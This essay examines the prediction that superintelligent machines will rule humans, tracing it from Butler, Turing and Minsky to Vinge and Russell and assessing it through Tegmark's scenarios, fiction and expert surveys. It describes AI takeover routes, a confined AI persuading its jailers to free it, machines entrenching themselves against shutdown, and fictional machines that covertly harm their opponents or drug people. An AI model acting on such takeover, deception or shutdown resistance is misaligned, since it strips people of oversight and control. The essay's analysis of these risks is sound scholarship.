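# Long-run human subordination to superior machines, and what the claim assumes about machine motives

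## The claim that machines will rule humans, and its parts

Some people predict that humanity will eventually build machines far more capable than itself and live under their rule, roughly as domestic animals live under their owners. They differ on whether the machines will be harsh masters or patient guardians. The idea goes back at least to the 1860s, well before electronic computers, and novelists, mathematicians and computer scientists have restated it ever since.

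One of the claim's best-known versions is attributed to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a long article in the November 1970 issue of Life magazine about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Minsky on what might happen if computers came to direct a country's economy or its nuclear defences. It quoted him as saying that once computers had control, people "might never get it back" and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. The famous line follows, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

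Minsky may never have said the line about pets. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, collected the complaints against Darrach's reporting. Bert Raphael, one of the scientists behind Shakey, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He added that the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach, although the article opens with a demonstration. McCorduck also reported that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations in the piece. Muehlhauser did not find the rebuttal, so it is unclear whether it covered the line about pets. The specific denials he did find concern a different line, a forecast of a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years", which Minsky later called made up. Later retellings have changed the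 line about pets further. Darrach's version expresses a faint hope that machines might keep humans as pets, but American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has Minsky saying that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets".

Minsky's (1984) epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names* is a safer guide to his views because he signed it. It discusses how people cope with things they do not understand. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series, quotes the epilogue's warning that the "ultimate risk" comes when people design programs that are "programmed to make themselves grow increasingly powerful". This worry is similar to the one in Life, but it does not mention pets.

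### Terms and premises

A superintelligence is a machine, or a group of machines, that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every kind of thinking. A system that outdid the best mathematicians, generals and salespeople at their own work would qualify, but a program that can only play chess would not, even if it beat every grandmaster. Muehlhauser notes that in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good similarly defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

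A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. For a person who loves music and saves up for concert tickets, hearing music is a final goal and saving money is an instrumental one. Saying that a machine has goals need not imply that it has feelings or consciousness. A chess program has winning as a goal in the sense that its moves steer the game towards a win, whatever the opponent does.

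Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what its makers, its users or humanity want. For example, a system installed to shorten a hospital's waiting list is aligned if it schedules operations better, and misaligned if it quietly deletes patients from the list. The first difficulty is giving the system the right instructions. According to the summary in The Engines of Our Ingenuity, Minsky warns in his epilogue that people rarely know exactly what they want and are poor at putting it into words.

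One more term is necessary for stating the claim. To have the final say is to be able to prevail when humans and machines disagree about something important. A government that can shut down an AI system over the system's resistance has the final say; a government that can only ask does not. With that in hand, the claim that machines will rule humans comes apart into four premises:

1. Capability: machines become far more capable than people.
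2. Power: that ability is enough to give them the final say.
3. Motive: their goals lead them to take the final say, or to keep it once they have it.
4. Survival: humans go on living under them.

The power premise is that machines could take control from humans, and the motive premise is that they would. People often confuse the two. If the power premise is false, superintelligent machines would work for people who could still shut them down. If the motive premise is false, machines could take over but would not, although Butler thought that people might gradually become dependent on machines that had no wants. The survival premise is that humans would still exist, which distinguishes machine rule from human extinction.

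Splitting the claim up also shows how much must be true for it to hold. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80 percent chance, given the earlier ones, should give the whole claim only about 41 percent. The remaining probability covers very different futures, some of them worse than subordination.

### From Butler to Russell

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines" in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863. It appeared less than four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler traced the pocket watch back to the cumbersome clocks of the thirteenth century. He asked what sort of creature would succeed man in "the supremacy of the earth" and answered that people were building it themselves.

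Butler based the capability premise on the pace of machine development. As the book chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin* summarises his reasoning, machinery had developed far faster than the animal and vegetable kingdoms and was increasingly able to regulate itself. He based the power premise on the growing number of people who spent their lives tending machines. He also gave a reason to expect humans to survive, which few of his successors did. The machines would need people to feed them, repair them and produce their young, so they would look after people much as people look after horses and dogs. He described the machines as free of ambition, jealousy and avarice, and thought they would come to rule without scheming for it.

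Butler reworked the letter in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed its advanced machines for fear of them. A learned Erewhonian argues that machines will "rule us with a rod of iron, but they will not eat us". Another replies that machines are merely extra limbs, and that a man with a spade is a man with a longer forearm. It is hard to judge how seriously Butler meant any of this, but later writers took it seriously.

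Alan Turing made this claim in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. The British mathematician spent most of the lecture arguing that a machine able to learn from experience could come to imitate a human mind very closely. He then said in a few sentences that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, that they would not die, and that they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. People should therefore expect them at some stage "to take control", as in *Erewhon*. Turing did not explain why greater intelligence should lead to control, or why the machines would want it. He evidently assumed that people would survive, because he pictured them still busy trying to understand what the machines were telling them.

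Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, supplied the most quoted comparison after Minsky's. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* repeats the popular version, in which he imagines a time when "we will be to robots what dogs are to humans" and adds that he is rooting for the machines. In the fuller interview, *Profile of Claude Shannon* (Liversidge, 1987), these remarks answer two different questions. Shannon said he was rooting for machines when Liversidge asked whether strong chess computers depressed him, and he made the dog comparison later, when asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. (Omni magazine had run the interview in a slightly different form, so an editor may have joined the remarks.) Taken separately, the remarks express enthusiasm for clever gadgets and a guess about relative ability, and neither expresses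 a wish for machines to rule people.

Shannon doubted that machines would rule humans. In the early 1960s, in a passage reprinted by Muehlhauser, he said a machine takeover was "a long way in the future" and that people might never have to face it. By 1989 he found it plausible that machines would be "beyond humans" within a few decades, but he told the journalist John Horgan that he was not worried: "I think so long as we build them, they won't take over." The exchange, which appears in Horgan's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, makes Shannon the clearest early example of someone who accepted the capability premise but rejected the conclusion.

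Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, accepted both. Kelly (2010), in *Singular Visionary*, introduced him as someone who believed that machines were about to rule people as people have ruled animals. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon afterwards. He listed the automation of increasingly high-level jobs among the early signs. He gave the power premise more support than anyone before him. He compared a confined superhuman machine to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over what felt like years, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would happen to set them free. Vinge also argued that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He was much less sure than Butler that humans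 would survive, and he listed physical extinction among the possibilities.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the worry its current name, the "gorilla problem," in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines much more intelligent than they are. The name refers to the ancestors of today's gorillas, which accidentally gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago. Gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them. Unlike most earlier writers, Russell also argued for the motive premise, on the grounds that people have trouble specifying what they want.

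| | Capability | Power | Motive | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | argued from the pace of invention | argued from human service to machines | thought ambition unnecessary | argued from machines' need for human labour |
| Turing | argued at length | took for granted | did not discuss | took for granted |
| Minsky, as Darrach quoted him | predicted, from machines that educate themselves | argued from the cost of switching off | touched on: nothing guarantees that machines will put human interests first | left to luck |
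| Shannon | argued from trends in machinery | doubted | did not discuss | took for granted |
| Vinge | argued from trends in computing | argued from the failure of confinement | mostly took for granted | left open |
| Russell | treated as likely enough to prepare for | argued from the gorillas | argued from badly specified objectives | left open |

Most of the effort behind the claim went into capability. The part about motives is the least developed, even though motives almost entirely determine whether a machine would be a master, a guardian or an obedient servant.

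### Does greater ability bring the final say?

The gorillas are the best evidence for the power premise. An adult gorilla is far stronger than a person, but its strength doesn't protect the species, because people decide which forests stand. People gained control over the gorillas' future without setting out to govern them, by clearing land, hunting and later founding reserves, all for their own reasons.

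People prevail over gorillas because they have rifles, roads, language and the stored knowledge of many generations. An unarmed person alone in a forest would do badly against a silverback. The comparison therefore fits a large population of machines with its own tools much better than it fits one clever program in a data centre. It also differs in that gorillas did not design humans, whereas people choose which machines to build and can test and alter them before relying on them. Shannon's reassurance depends on this advantage, which may not last. Darrach reported that researchers at Project MAC, Minsky's group at MIT, expected computers to begin designing better computers, and that these might grow too complex for anyone to keep track of. In that case "so long as we build them" would stop being true.

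Human politics seems to be strong evidence against the power premise. Physicists and chess champions seldom run countries, and the people who do are rarely the cleverest available. Rulers hold power because soldiers, officials, voters and creditors go along with them, and cleverness is only one way to win that cooperation, often a poor one. If intelligence does not bring power among people, it is unclear why it would for machines.

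Part of the answer is that all these people are close in ability. A brilliant person and an average one differ far less than either differs from a gorilla, so the record of human politics covers a narrow range of ability and is a weak guide to what happens outside it. Superintelligence, as defined above, also includes the skills that win power, such as persuasion and strategy. In the Life article, Minsky listed playing office politics alongside reading Shakespeare. A program can also run in thousands of copies, while even a gifted politician is one person with limited hours.

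The objection that clever people do not rule holds up fairly well while machines have to work through people. A superintelligent adviser still needs somebody to follow its advice, and people can refuse good advice out of suspicion or spite. The objection loses most of its force once machines can run industry. Clever people fail to rule largely because they depend on others for food, weapons and obedience, and machines that could mine, build, repair and police for themselves would not depend on people in this way. The objection would then apply mainly to a single machine facing rivals, since other machines would also command resources and some might side with people. But people would then keep the final say only if those machines stayed loyal, which depends on the machines' motives.

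The other objection is that computers physically depend on people, who staff the power stations that run them and supply and repair the factories that make their chips. In a second 1951 talk, broadcast by the BBC, Turing himself mentioned that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

Butler's letter already contains one reply. He insisted that the machines would need human labour and took this as a reason to expect good treatment, with the machines still in charge. Machines could depend on human workers and still rule them, just as a landowner who cannot plough still owns the land. Minsky, if Darrach quoted him correctly, replied that switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defends it "is like cutting off its food supply". With the American system off, he said, the Russians, whom he put about three years behind in AI, would have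 the country at their mercy. Being able to switch a system off is therefore of little use to people who would be badly harmed by doing so, or who dare not do it before their rivals do.

The physical objection weakens in steps. It is close to decisive while people run the power stations and could manage without the machines. Once machines manage the supply of food, money and medicine, people can still stop them, but only by harming themselves, and the outcome depends on which side can better bear the loss. The objection no longer holds when machines can run their entire supply chain without human help, from mining and refining through chipmaking to repairing the robots that do the work. If the chain still includes even one plant that only people can operate and that the machines cannot replace, people can stop the machines by refusing to run it. Once no such plant remains, people could still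 attack the installations, but they would be fighting an opponent that plans better than they do and can rebuild what it loses.

Superior thinking alone does not give machines the final say, but it very probably would if they also had an industrial base that could run without human labor, unless equally capable machines were on the human side. Vinge's example of the prisoner suggests that a superintelligence might persuade people to build that base, and people also have ordinary commercial reasons to build it unprompted.

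### Predicting machine rule and judging it

None of the four premises implies that machine rule would be bad. They are predictions, which facts about machines and economies can support or undermine. That judgement depends instead on what people value, such as comfort, freedom or the survival of the species. A reader can accept all four premises and welcome the result, or think machine rule very unlikely and still regard it as the worst thing that could happen to humanity.

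The early writers and their colleagues did divide in this way. In Darrach's article, the computer-memory expert Ross Quillian hoped that people and machines could collaborate without conflict, but said that if he had to choose, his loyalties would "go to intelligent life", whatever medium it arose in. Asked in the same article whether circuits had replaced protoplasm, Minsky answered, "And why not?" The comparison with animals doesn't resolve the disagreement, because people can also disagree about whether a well-kept dog is fortunate or a captive.

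Butler expressed both attitudes in one letter. He predicted that people would probably be better off domesticated under the machines than in their present wild state. He then called for war to the death against every machine, and added that if readers thought this impossible, it only proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest" (quoted in IFLScience's *In 1863 Samuel Butler Predicted AI Would Rise And Rule Over Humanity*).

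## What counts as subordination, and the range of outcomes

Subordination is a lasting condition in which living humans lack the final say and machines have it. To test for this, suppose that a society's people thought the matter over and wanted a different arrangement, but the machines did not. If the machines would get their way, the people are subordinate, even if they are rich, healthy and pleased with how things are. People who would get their way are not subordinate, however much work the machines do for them.

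The disagreement may never happen. A tenant whose landlord can evict her at a week's notice has an insecure tenancy even if she lives in the flat for forty years without trouble.

The phrase "thought the matter over" excludes passing moods. Drivers who curse a town's traffic computer during a jam do not want to be rid of it. The phrase also excludes wants that the machines have planted. If a machine drugged its subjects into contentment, they would never oppose it, and they would count as free under a test that took their contentment at face value. The wants that count are therefore the ones people would form if they had accurate information and nobody had tampered with their minds. The test is harder to apply as a result, because nobody can observe what people would have wanted. An observer can instead check what happens to people who object, and whether people are able to find out how they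 are governed.

### Dependence, disempowerment and extinction

Dependence means needing machines for things people cannot provide for themselves, regardless of who has the final say. A kidney patient depends on a dialysis machine but takes no orders from it. A village that grows its own food and depends on no machine is still subordinate if armed drones would stop it from ever building a radio.

Disempowerment is the loss, sudden or gradual, of people's ability to shape their collective future. Subordination is the kind of disempowerment in which machines gain that ability. People can also lose it to a human dictator, or to undirected competition between firms and states.

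Extinction does not count as subordination, because it leaves nobody to overrule. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists both the marginalisation and the extinction of humanity among the hypothesised results of losing control of AI. It adds that losing control need not be catastrophic, and gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without making the internet collapse. These viruses are out of control but do not have the final say over anything, so losing control of software does not by itself make humans subordinate to it.

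### Four hard cases

Airline passengers trust their lives to an autopilot for hours at a time, and hardly any of them could land the plane if it failed. They are still not subordinate to it, because pilots can disconnect it, airlines can remove it, and regulators can ground every aircraft that carries it. Passengers have little say during the flight because the crew is in charge. They would be subordinate to the autopilot if the crew could not disconnect it and no government could ground the fleet. The flight might feel exactly the same in that case, so smooth and comfortable service does not show who has the final say.

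Suppose a territory's governor commands the only army, but is fond of the inhabitants and has never overruled them. They pass their own laws and elect their own mayors. If they voted to dismiss the governor and the governor refused to go, they could not force the governor out, so they are subordinate, though to a person rather than a machine. The case is harder to judge if the governor would step down out of kindness when asked. The inhabitants would then get what they wanted, but only by permission, which the governor could withdraw at any time. The political philosopher Philip Pettit uses the term "domination" for exposure to such power.

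A machine guardian that always deferred to people would still leave them in the same position, unless it would defer even when it disagreed. If it obeyed even instructions it judged to be mistakes, and could not lose this trait, it would be a very powerful servant. If it obeyed only because it currently saw no reason to refuse, it would still be governing them, though it could look identical to the servant for years.

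A few people might rule everyone else by means of obedient machines. Most people would then be as powerless as under any machine ruler, but this would be human tyranny rather than subordination to machines, because the rulers would win any disagreement with the machines. The difference matters because human rulers grow old, quarrel and strike bargains, and rebels who captured them might gain command of the machines as well. The arrangement could still turn into subordination later, if the rulers came to rely on machines that they could no longer overrule. People who work on these risks distinguish the two. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, taken before a summit in February 2026, listed human takeover with the help of AI separately from takeover by misaligned AI (x-risk is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). Of the 59 respondents,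 43 wanted their field to put more effort into addressing AI-assisted human takeover, while the respondents as a group leaned slightly, on average, towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI.

Whether the right to leave frees people from machine control depends on where they can go. If machines run every farm, port and habitable valley, leaving would mean starving. A real exit needs a place outside the machines' control where people can live on tolerable terms. Even then, those who would rather stay and change the rules lack the final say, just as the right to emigrate does not give anyone a vote at home. Being able to leave may still improve their treatment if the machines want them to stay, much as employers tend to pay better in a town with other employers.

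### Tegmark's scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark set out twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) defines each in a sentence or two. In three of them, living humans are clearly subordinate to machines.

In Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. The AI has studied human behaviour, brains and genes and formed a subtle idea of what makes people flourish. It divides the Earth into sectors with their own laws, so that a religious person can move to one where the rules of their religion apply. In every sector, it bans harming others, making weapons, evading surveillance and trying to build a rival superintelligence. Disease, poverty and crime have disappeared, but some people are still dissatisfied because they want more children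 than the AI allows, resent the surveillance or find their lives hollow. They can move to another sector, but they have no power over the system as a whole.

The protector god is an AI that is close to all-knowing and all-powerful, and it raises human happiness only in ways that leave people feeling in control of their own destiny. It hides well enough that many of them doubt it exists. Elections and parliaments could carry on as before, but each decision would stand only as long as the AI let it. People would sincerely but wrongly report that they had the final say. They would also endure some avoidable suffering, because an AI that cured every disease overnight would reveal its existence.

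In the zookeeper scenario, an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. The definition doesn't specify what happened to everyone else, and zoos keep only enough animals for display or breeding. Innovation Vista, a consultancy, lists the zookeeper under "friendly AI" in its summary of Tegmark's chapter, together with the benevolent dictator and the protector god. That label fits only in the weak sense that the AI is willing to have humans around.

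The gatekeeper is a borderline case. It is a superintelligence whose goal is to prevent any other superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. In this scenario, helper robots slightly less intelligent than people are everywhere, and technological progress is stunted forever. People still decide for themselves about taxes, war and marriage, but they cannot overrule the gatekeeper on building another superintelligence. Enforcing the ban presumably requires watching all advanced computing, and the ban also rules out whatever a second superintelligence might have discovered. A determined people could escape an unamendable constitutional clause by throwing out the whole constitution, but they cannot throw out the gatekeeper. They are therefore subordinate on this one subject, and whether the society as a whole counts as subordinate depends on how much that subject matters.

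The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has advocated a "Nanny AI" with wider duties. It would also keep people from destroying themselves, for instance by slowing technology down until society had time to adjust. Each added duty gives people another subject on which they would lose, and brings the gatekeeper closer to the benevolent dictator. (Whether people should install such a ruler by choice is a separate matter.)

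The other eight scenarios include two utopias. In the libertarian utopia, humans and superintelligences coexist under property rights. In the egalitarian utopia, property is abolished and people have a guaranteed income. In "enslaved god," humans confine the AI and use it. In "conquerors," AI gets rid of humans, while in "descendants" it replaces them so gracefully that they approve. In the remaining three, a surveillance state bans the research ("1984"), society goes back to an Amish way of life ("reversion"), or humanity kills itself off before building a superintelligence ("self-destruction").

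The scenarios can be ordered by who has the final say, how well people live and whether the arrangement can be undone, but the three orderings do not match. The benevolent dictator and the zookeeper both have complete power, yet life under them is very different. A person might well prefer the benevolent dictator to a poor and violent society that governs itself.

Subordination is locked in when it has become practically impossible to reverse. People without the final say cannot end it against the machines' wishes, but it can end in other ways. The machines might hand power back, as a regent does when a child monarch comes of age, or they might break down or lose to other machines. Fifty years of machine rule with a secure end date would be a much smaller loss than the same rule forever, even if the fifty years felt no different to those who lived through them.

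### Three fictional societies

Novelists have worked out some of these arrangements in much more detail. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052, four giant computers called the Machines manage the world economy, one for each region. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, notices small inefficiencies that the Machines should not have produced, and that have hurt people and companies connected with the Society for Humanity, a movement opposed to the Machines. Byerley suspects the Society of disobeying the Machines' instructions on purpose, and wants to suppress it. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, tells him that the Machines are making the errors deliberately. Asimov's robots obey a First Law that forbids them to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm, and the Machines have extended this law to humanity as a whole. They have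 concluded that humanity needs them, so they do a little harm to their opponents to protect their own position, and keep quiet about it to avoid anger and resistance.

The Machines want humanity to be safe and prosperous. People have lost control of the economy, and with it the direction of history, and almost none of them know it. Byerley is horrified. Calvin replies that people never had such control, because their need to survive had always left them at the mercy of economic and environmental forces. Her reply is weaker than it sounds because the Machines single out the people who organise against them, while a drought limits what people can do whether or not they organise against it. The Society is a minority, so the story leaves open what would happen if most of humanity turned against the Machines, although the Machines' method works on opponents long before they become a majority.

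Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is about machines with a similar instruction and a much worse result. The humanoids are robots from a distant planet, built "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". In practice, they put guarding people ahead of obeying them. They take over driving, cooking and carpentry because people might hurt themselves, and they install doors that only a humanoid can open. They drug people who remain unhappy, and operate on their brains if the drug fails. Their inventor, Sledge, tries to destroy the installation that controls them and fails. After they operate on him, he is cheerful and believes he only imagined inventing them.

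The humanoids want nothing for themselves. They want only to keep people safe, because Sledge specified safety and left out everything else that people care about. People lose every activity that carries a risk, and eventually the capacity to mind the loss. After his operation, Sledge would not vote to change anything, so the test cannot rely on what people say once machines have altered them. Sledge also caused the lock-in by making the humanoids' instructions impossible for humans to change, because he feared that people would turn the machines into weapons.

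Most readers would rather live in the Culture, the society in a series of novels by Iain M. Banks that began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987). Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run its starships and artificial worlds. Its human citizens live for centuries without money, illness or compulsory work, and almost without laws. The Culture depicts benevolent dependence, a form of subordination in which the machines provide for humans and treat them well. The Minds seem to want interesting problems, good company and a clear conscience, and nothing forces them to look after anybody.

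It is less obvious that the humans are subordinate at all. In a 1994 essay about the Culture, Banks wrote that anyone may propose a ballot on any issue and that each citizen, human or machine, has one vote. Dissenters can leave for the galaxy's many other civilisations, and one large faction broke away over a war. But humans have lost their part in the decisions that matter most. In *Excession* (1996), a secret group of Minds manoeuvres a cruel neighbouring species into war without asking the human citizens. If most humans wanted the Minds to stop running the worlds and the Minds refused, the humans could not make them. The Minds might well agree, but the humans would still depend on their permission, as people do under the governor who would step down if asked.

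| | Who has the final say | How well people live | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | people, except on building a superintelligence | as well as they can manage with limited technology | no |
| The Culture | the Minds, who usually defer | very well | individuals can leave; the rest need the Minds' consent |
| Benevolent dictator | the AI, openly | very well, under surveillance | only if the AI agrees |
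| Protector god | the AI, in secret | well, with some avoidable suffering | only if the AI agrees; many people do not know there is anything to undo |
| Asimov's Machines | the Machines, in secret | in peace and plenty | perhaps, if people found out and accepted the economic damage |
| Zookeeper | the AI, openly | alive and miserable | only if the AI agrees |
| Williamson's humanoids | the humanoids, openly | safe and idle, then drugged | no, by design |

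### Surveys that count the living with the dead

In every row of the table people are still alive. The best-known survey of expert opinion asked about such outcomes and extinction in a single question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey in autumn 2023, and about 15 percent of the people it contacted took part. It asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent received one of three versions at random:

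| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause the outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

A researcher certain that machines would kill everyone should have answered 100 percent, and so should one certain that they would keep everyone in a miserable zoo. A researcher who expected something like the Culture could have defended either 0 or 100, depending on whether a delightful life without the final say counts as "severe" disempowerment. The published numbers therefore don't show which of these outcomes a researcher expected.

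They are also rough because the answers to the two versions are inconsistent. The second version describes a narrower event than the first, since losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome. It should therefore get lower answers, but its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, but random assignment should have made the groups similar, and Grace and colleagues warn that wording affected answers elsewhere in the survey.

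Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to take part. He argued that their framing promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace, in *FAQ* (2025), addresses a related worry, that alarmed researchers were more likely to respond. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5 percent, so a surplus of alarmed respondents does not explain the headline figure. This is a good defence of the sample, but it does not address the problem that the question covers two outcomes.

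Later surveys have reused the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used an adapted version with a self-selected audience at Harvard, whose median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 percent band. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the original question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle nine-tenths of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the human researchers. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect what people have written, including published expert polls, so their agreement is weak evidence about the risk.

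The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* also asked a combined question, about extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent, from people who had mostly chosen their careers because they took the risk seriously. Their comments are more informative than these averages, because they show that respondents interpreted the question differently and so were not all estimating the same thing. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would count disempowerment only if few or no human values survived, and would leave out a successor species that people had empowered deliberately. A third wondered how much control most people have over their own time even today.

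Surveys that do separate outcomes mostly do so by the number of deaths. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which Hadshar describes in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent and of extinction through AI at 3 percent. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of general prediction, put them at 2.13 and 0.38 percent. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a newer panel, from May and June 2026, which considered an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. None of these figures would include the benevolent dictator or the zookeeper if either took control without killing anyone.

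A smaller project, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, came closer to addressing how people would live. In spring 2023 it brought together 11 people sceptical of the danger and 11 worried about it. The participants considered extinction, as well as large falls in population and very low self-reported well-being. These outcomes would include the zookeeper scenario, in which the captives are wretched, but not the benevolent dictator scenario, in which the subjects are mostly content.

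In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, cited in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. 63 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. At least some respondents therefore expected humans to lose control of AI without expecting AI to destroy them, although an AI that humans cannot control would not necessarily rule them.

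Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted by a reader in the comments under the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, distinguishes takeover from extinction. He guesses that if AI took over, about half of the people now living would die on average, and the chance of human extinction within 300 years would be around 25 percent. By those estimates, some humans would still be alive after 300 years in about three out of four takeovers, but the combined question would probably count every takeover.

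## Does intelligence by itself bring a wish to rule, or a wish to do good?

The zookeeper and the benevolent dictator have the same power over people but use it differently because they want different things. Two popular views assume instead that how well an agent thinks determines what it wants. One holds that anything clever enough will want to be in charge, and the other that it will work out what is right and do it. If the first were true, the motive premise would need no further argument. If the second were true, people would have little to fear from machine rule.

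### The wish to dominate

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), a short essay for the website Edge, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the view that intelligence brings a wish to rule. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and treats the goal itself as a separate matter. He attributes human tyrants to hormone-sensitive circuits that natural selection shaped in the brains of one primate species. In his view, people who expect a clever machine to depose its masters are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence in general.

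The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument four years later in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Intelligence helped humanity's ancestors gain rank, and rank helped them leave offspring, so people tend to think of intelligence and ambition as one thing. In other intelligent animals, the two don't always occur together. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either. The sexes presumably differ much less in intelligence than in their inclination to fight, so intelligence is a poor explanation for the fighting. AI systems never had to evolve a survival instinct, and Zador and LeCun conclude that the systems' intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

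The elephants are enough to refute the claim that intelligence always brings a drive to dominate, but they do not support the conclusion that machines will stay under human command. For that, people would also have to succeed in giving machines the goals they intend, and those goals would have to give the machines no other reason to take control. Pinker trusted engineers to build in safeguards with the same common sense that went into table saws, and expected slow progress to leave plenty of time for corrections. He also thought people would probably never have enough economic motive to build a machine that exceeded the human mind. The forecasts about pace and motive have both failed, so the conclusion now depends more on the safeguards.

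A machine without primate ambition could still take control because control would help it achieve some other goal (the instrumental convergence argument), much as people came to control gorillas' future while pursuing other ends. It could also pick up human ambitions from the writing it learned from. Pinker, Zador and LeCun remove one reason to expect machine rule, but not these two.

### Does competition breed selfish machines?

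Their argument also has the factual premise that natural selection does not act on AI systems. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, denies this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He points out that selection does not require DNA. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions. Any population can evolve if its members differ, later members resemble the earlier ones they derive from, and some variants spread faster than others.

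AI systems clearly meet the first condition, variation. Many companies build them, and customers adapt them further, so an army's system differs from a retailer's. The condition would not be met only if a single AI overtook all its rivals almost overnight, and Hendrycks thinks a gradual spread of many systems is more likely.

AI systems meet the second condition, inheritance, in an unusual way. Developers can copy a model exactly, build a new one out of an old one, or train one model to imitate another. Even a model trained from scratch usually reuses designs and data that worked before. But developers also borrow ideas from rival companies and make large jumps between versions. In animals, selection accumulates small changes within separate lines of descent. Borrowing and large jumps both disrupt this process.

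The third condition, differential survival, holds in any market. Users adopt some systems and abandon others, and companies imitate whatever sells.

Hendrycks then argues that selfish traits would spread. "Selfish" here has its biological meaning of behaviour that spreads an agent's own copies at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. If one AI system is easy to switch off and another is so entangled in a company's daily work that switching it off would be disruptive, the second is more likely to be running a year later. Similarly, if one firm's AI follows the rule "don't break the law" and a competitor's follows "don't get caught breaking the law", the second AI has more options and will sometimes win business because of them. No designer in either example set out to build a selfish machine. Hendrycks also doubts that the usual evolutionary sources of kindness would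 protect people. Animals help relatives and others that can return the favour, but an AI's nearest relatives are other AIs, and humans may eventually have little to offer a superintelligence.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's three conditions. Breeders have long killed dogs that attack people, or refused to breed from them, and most breeds are gentle as a result. Boudry and Friederich argue that whether selection favours selfishness depends on who controls reproduction. In the wild, traits spread through the animals that survive and mate, which usually favours selfishness, whereas breeders choose which traits to spread in domestic animals. AI is so far domesticated in this sense, because people decide which systems to build, copy and release. Hendrycks defines selection broadly enough to include dog breeding, but his conclusion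 about selfishness follows only for selection that nobody directs.

Boudry and Friederich do not think commercial competition changes this. Aviation became safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and its inner workings are obscure. But farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. They had accidents, such as poisonous potatoes, but these did not make their crops steadily more selfish.

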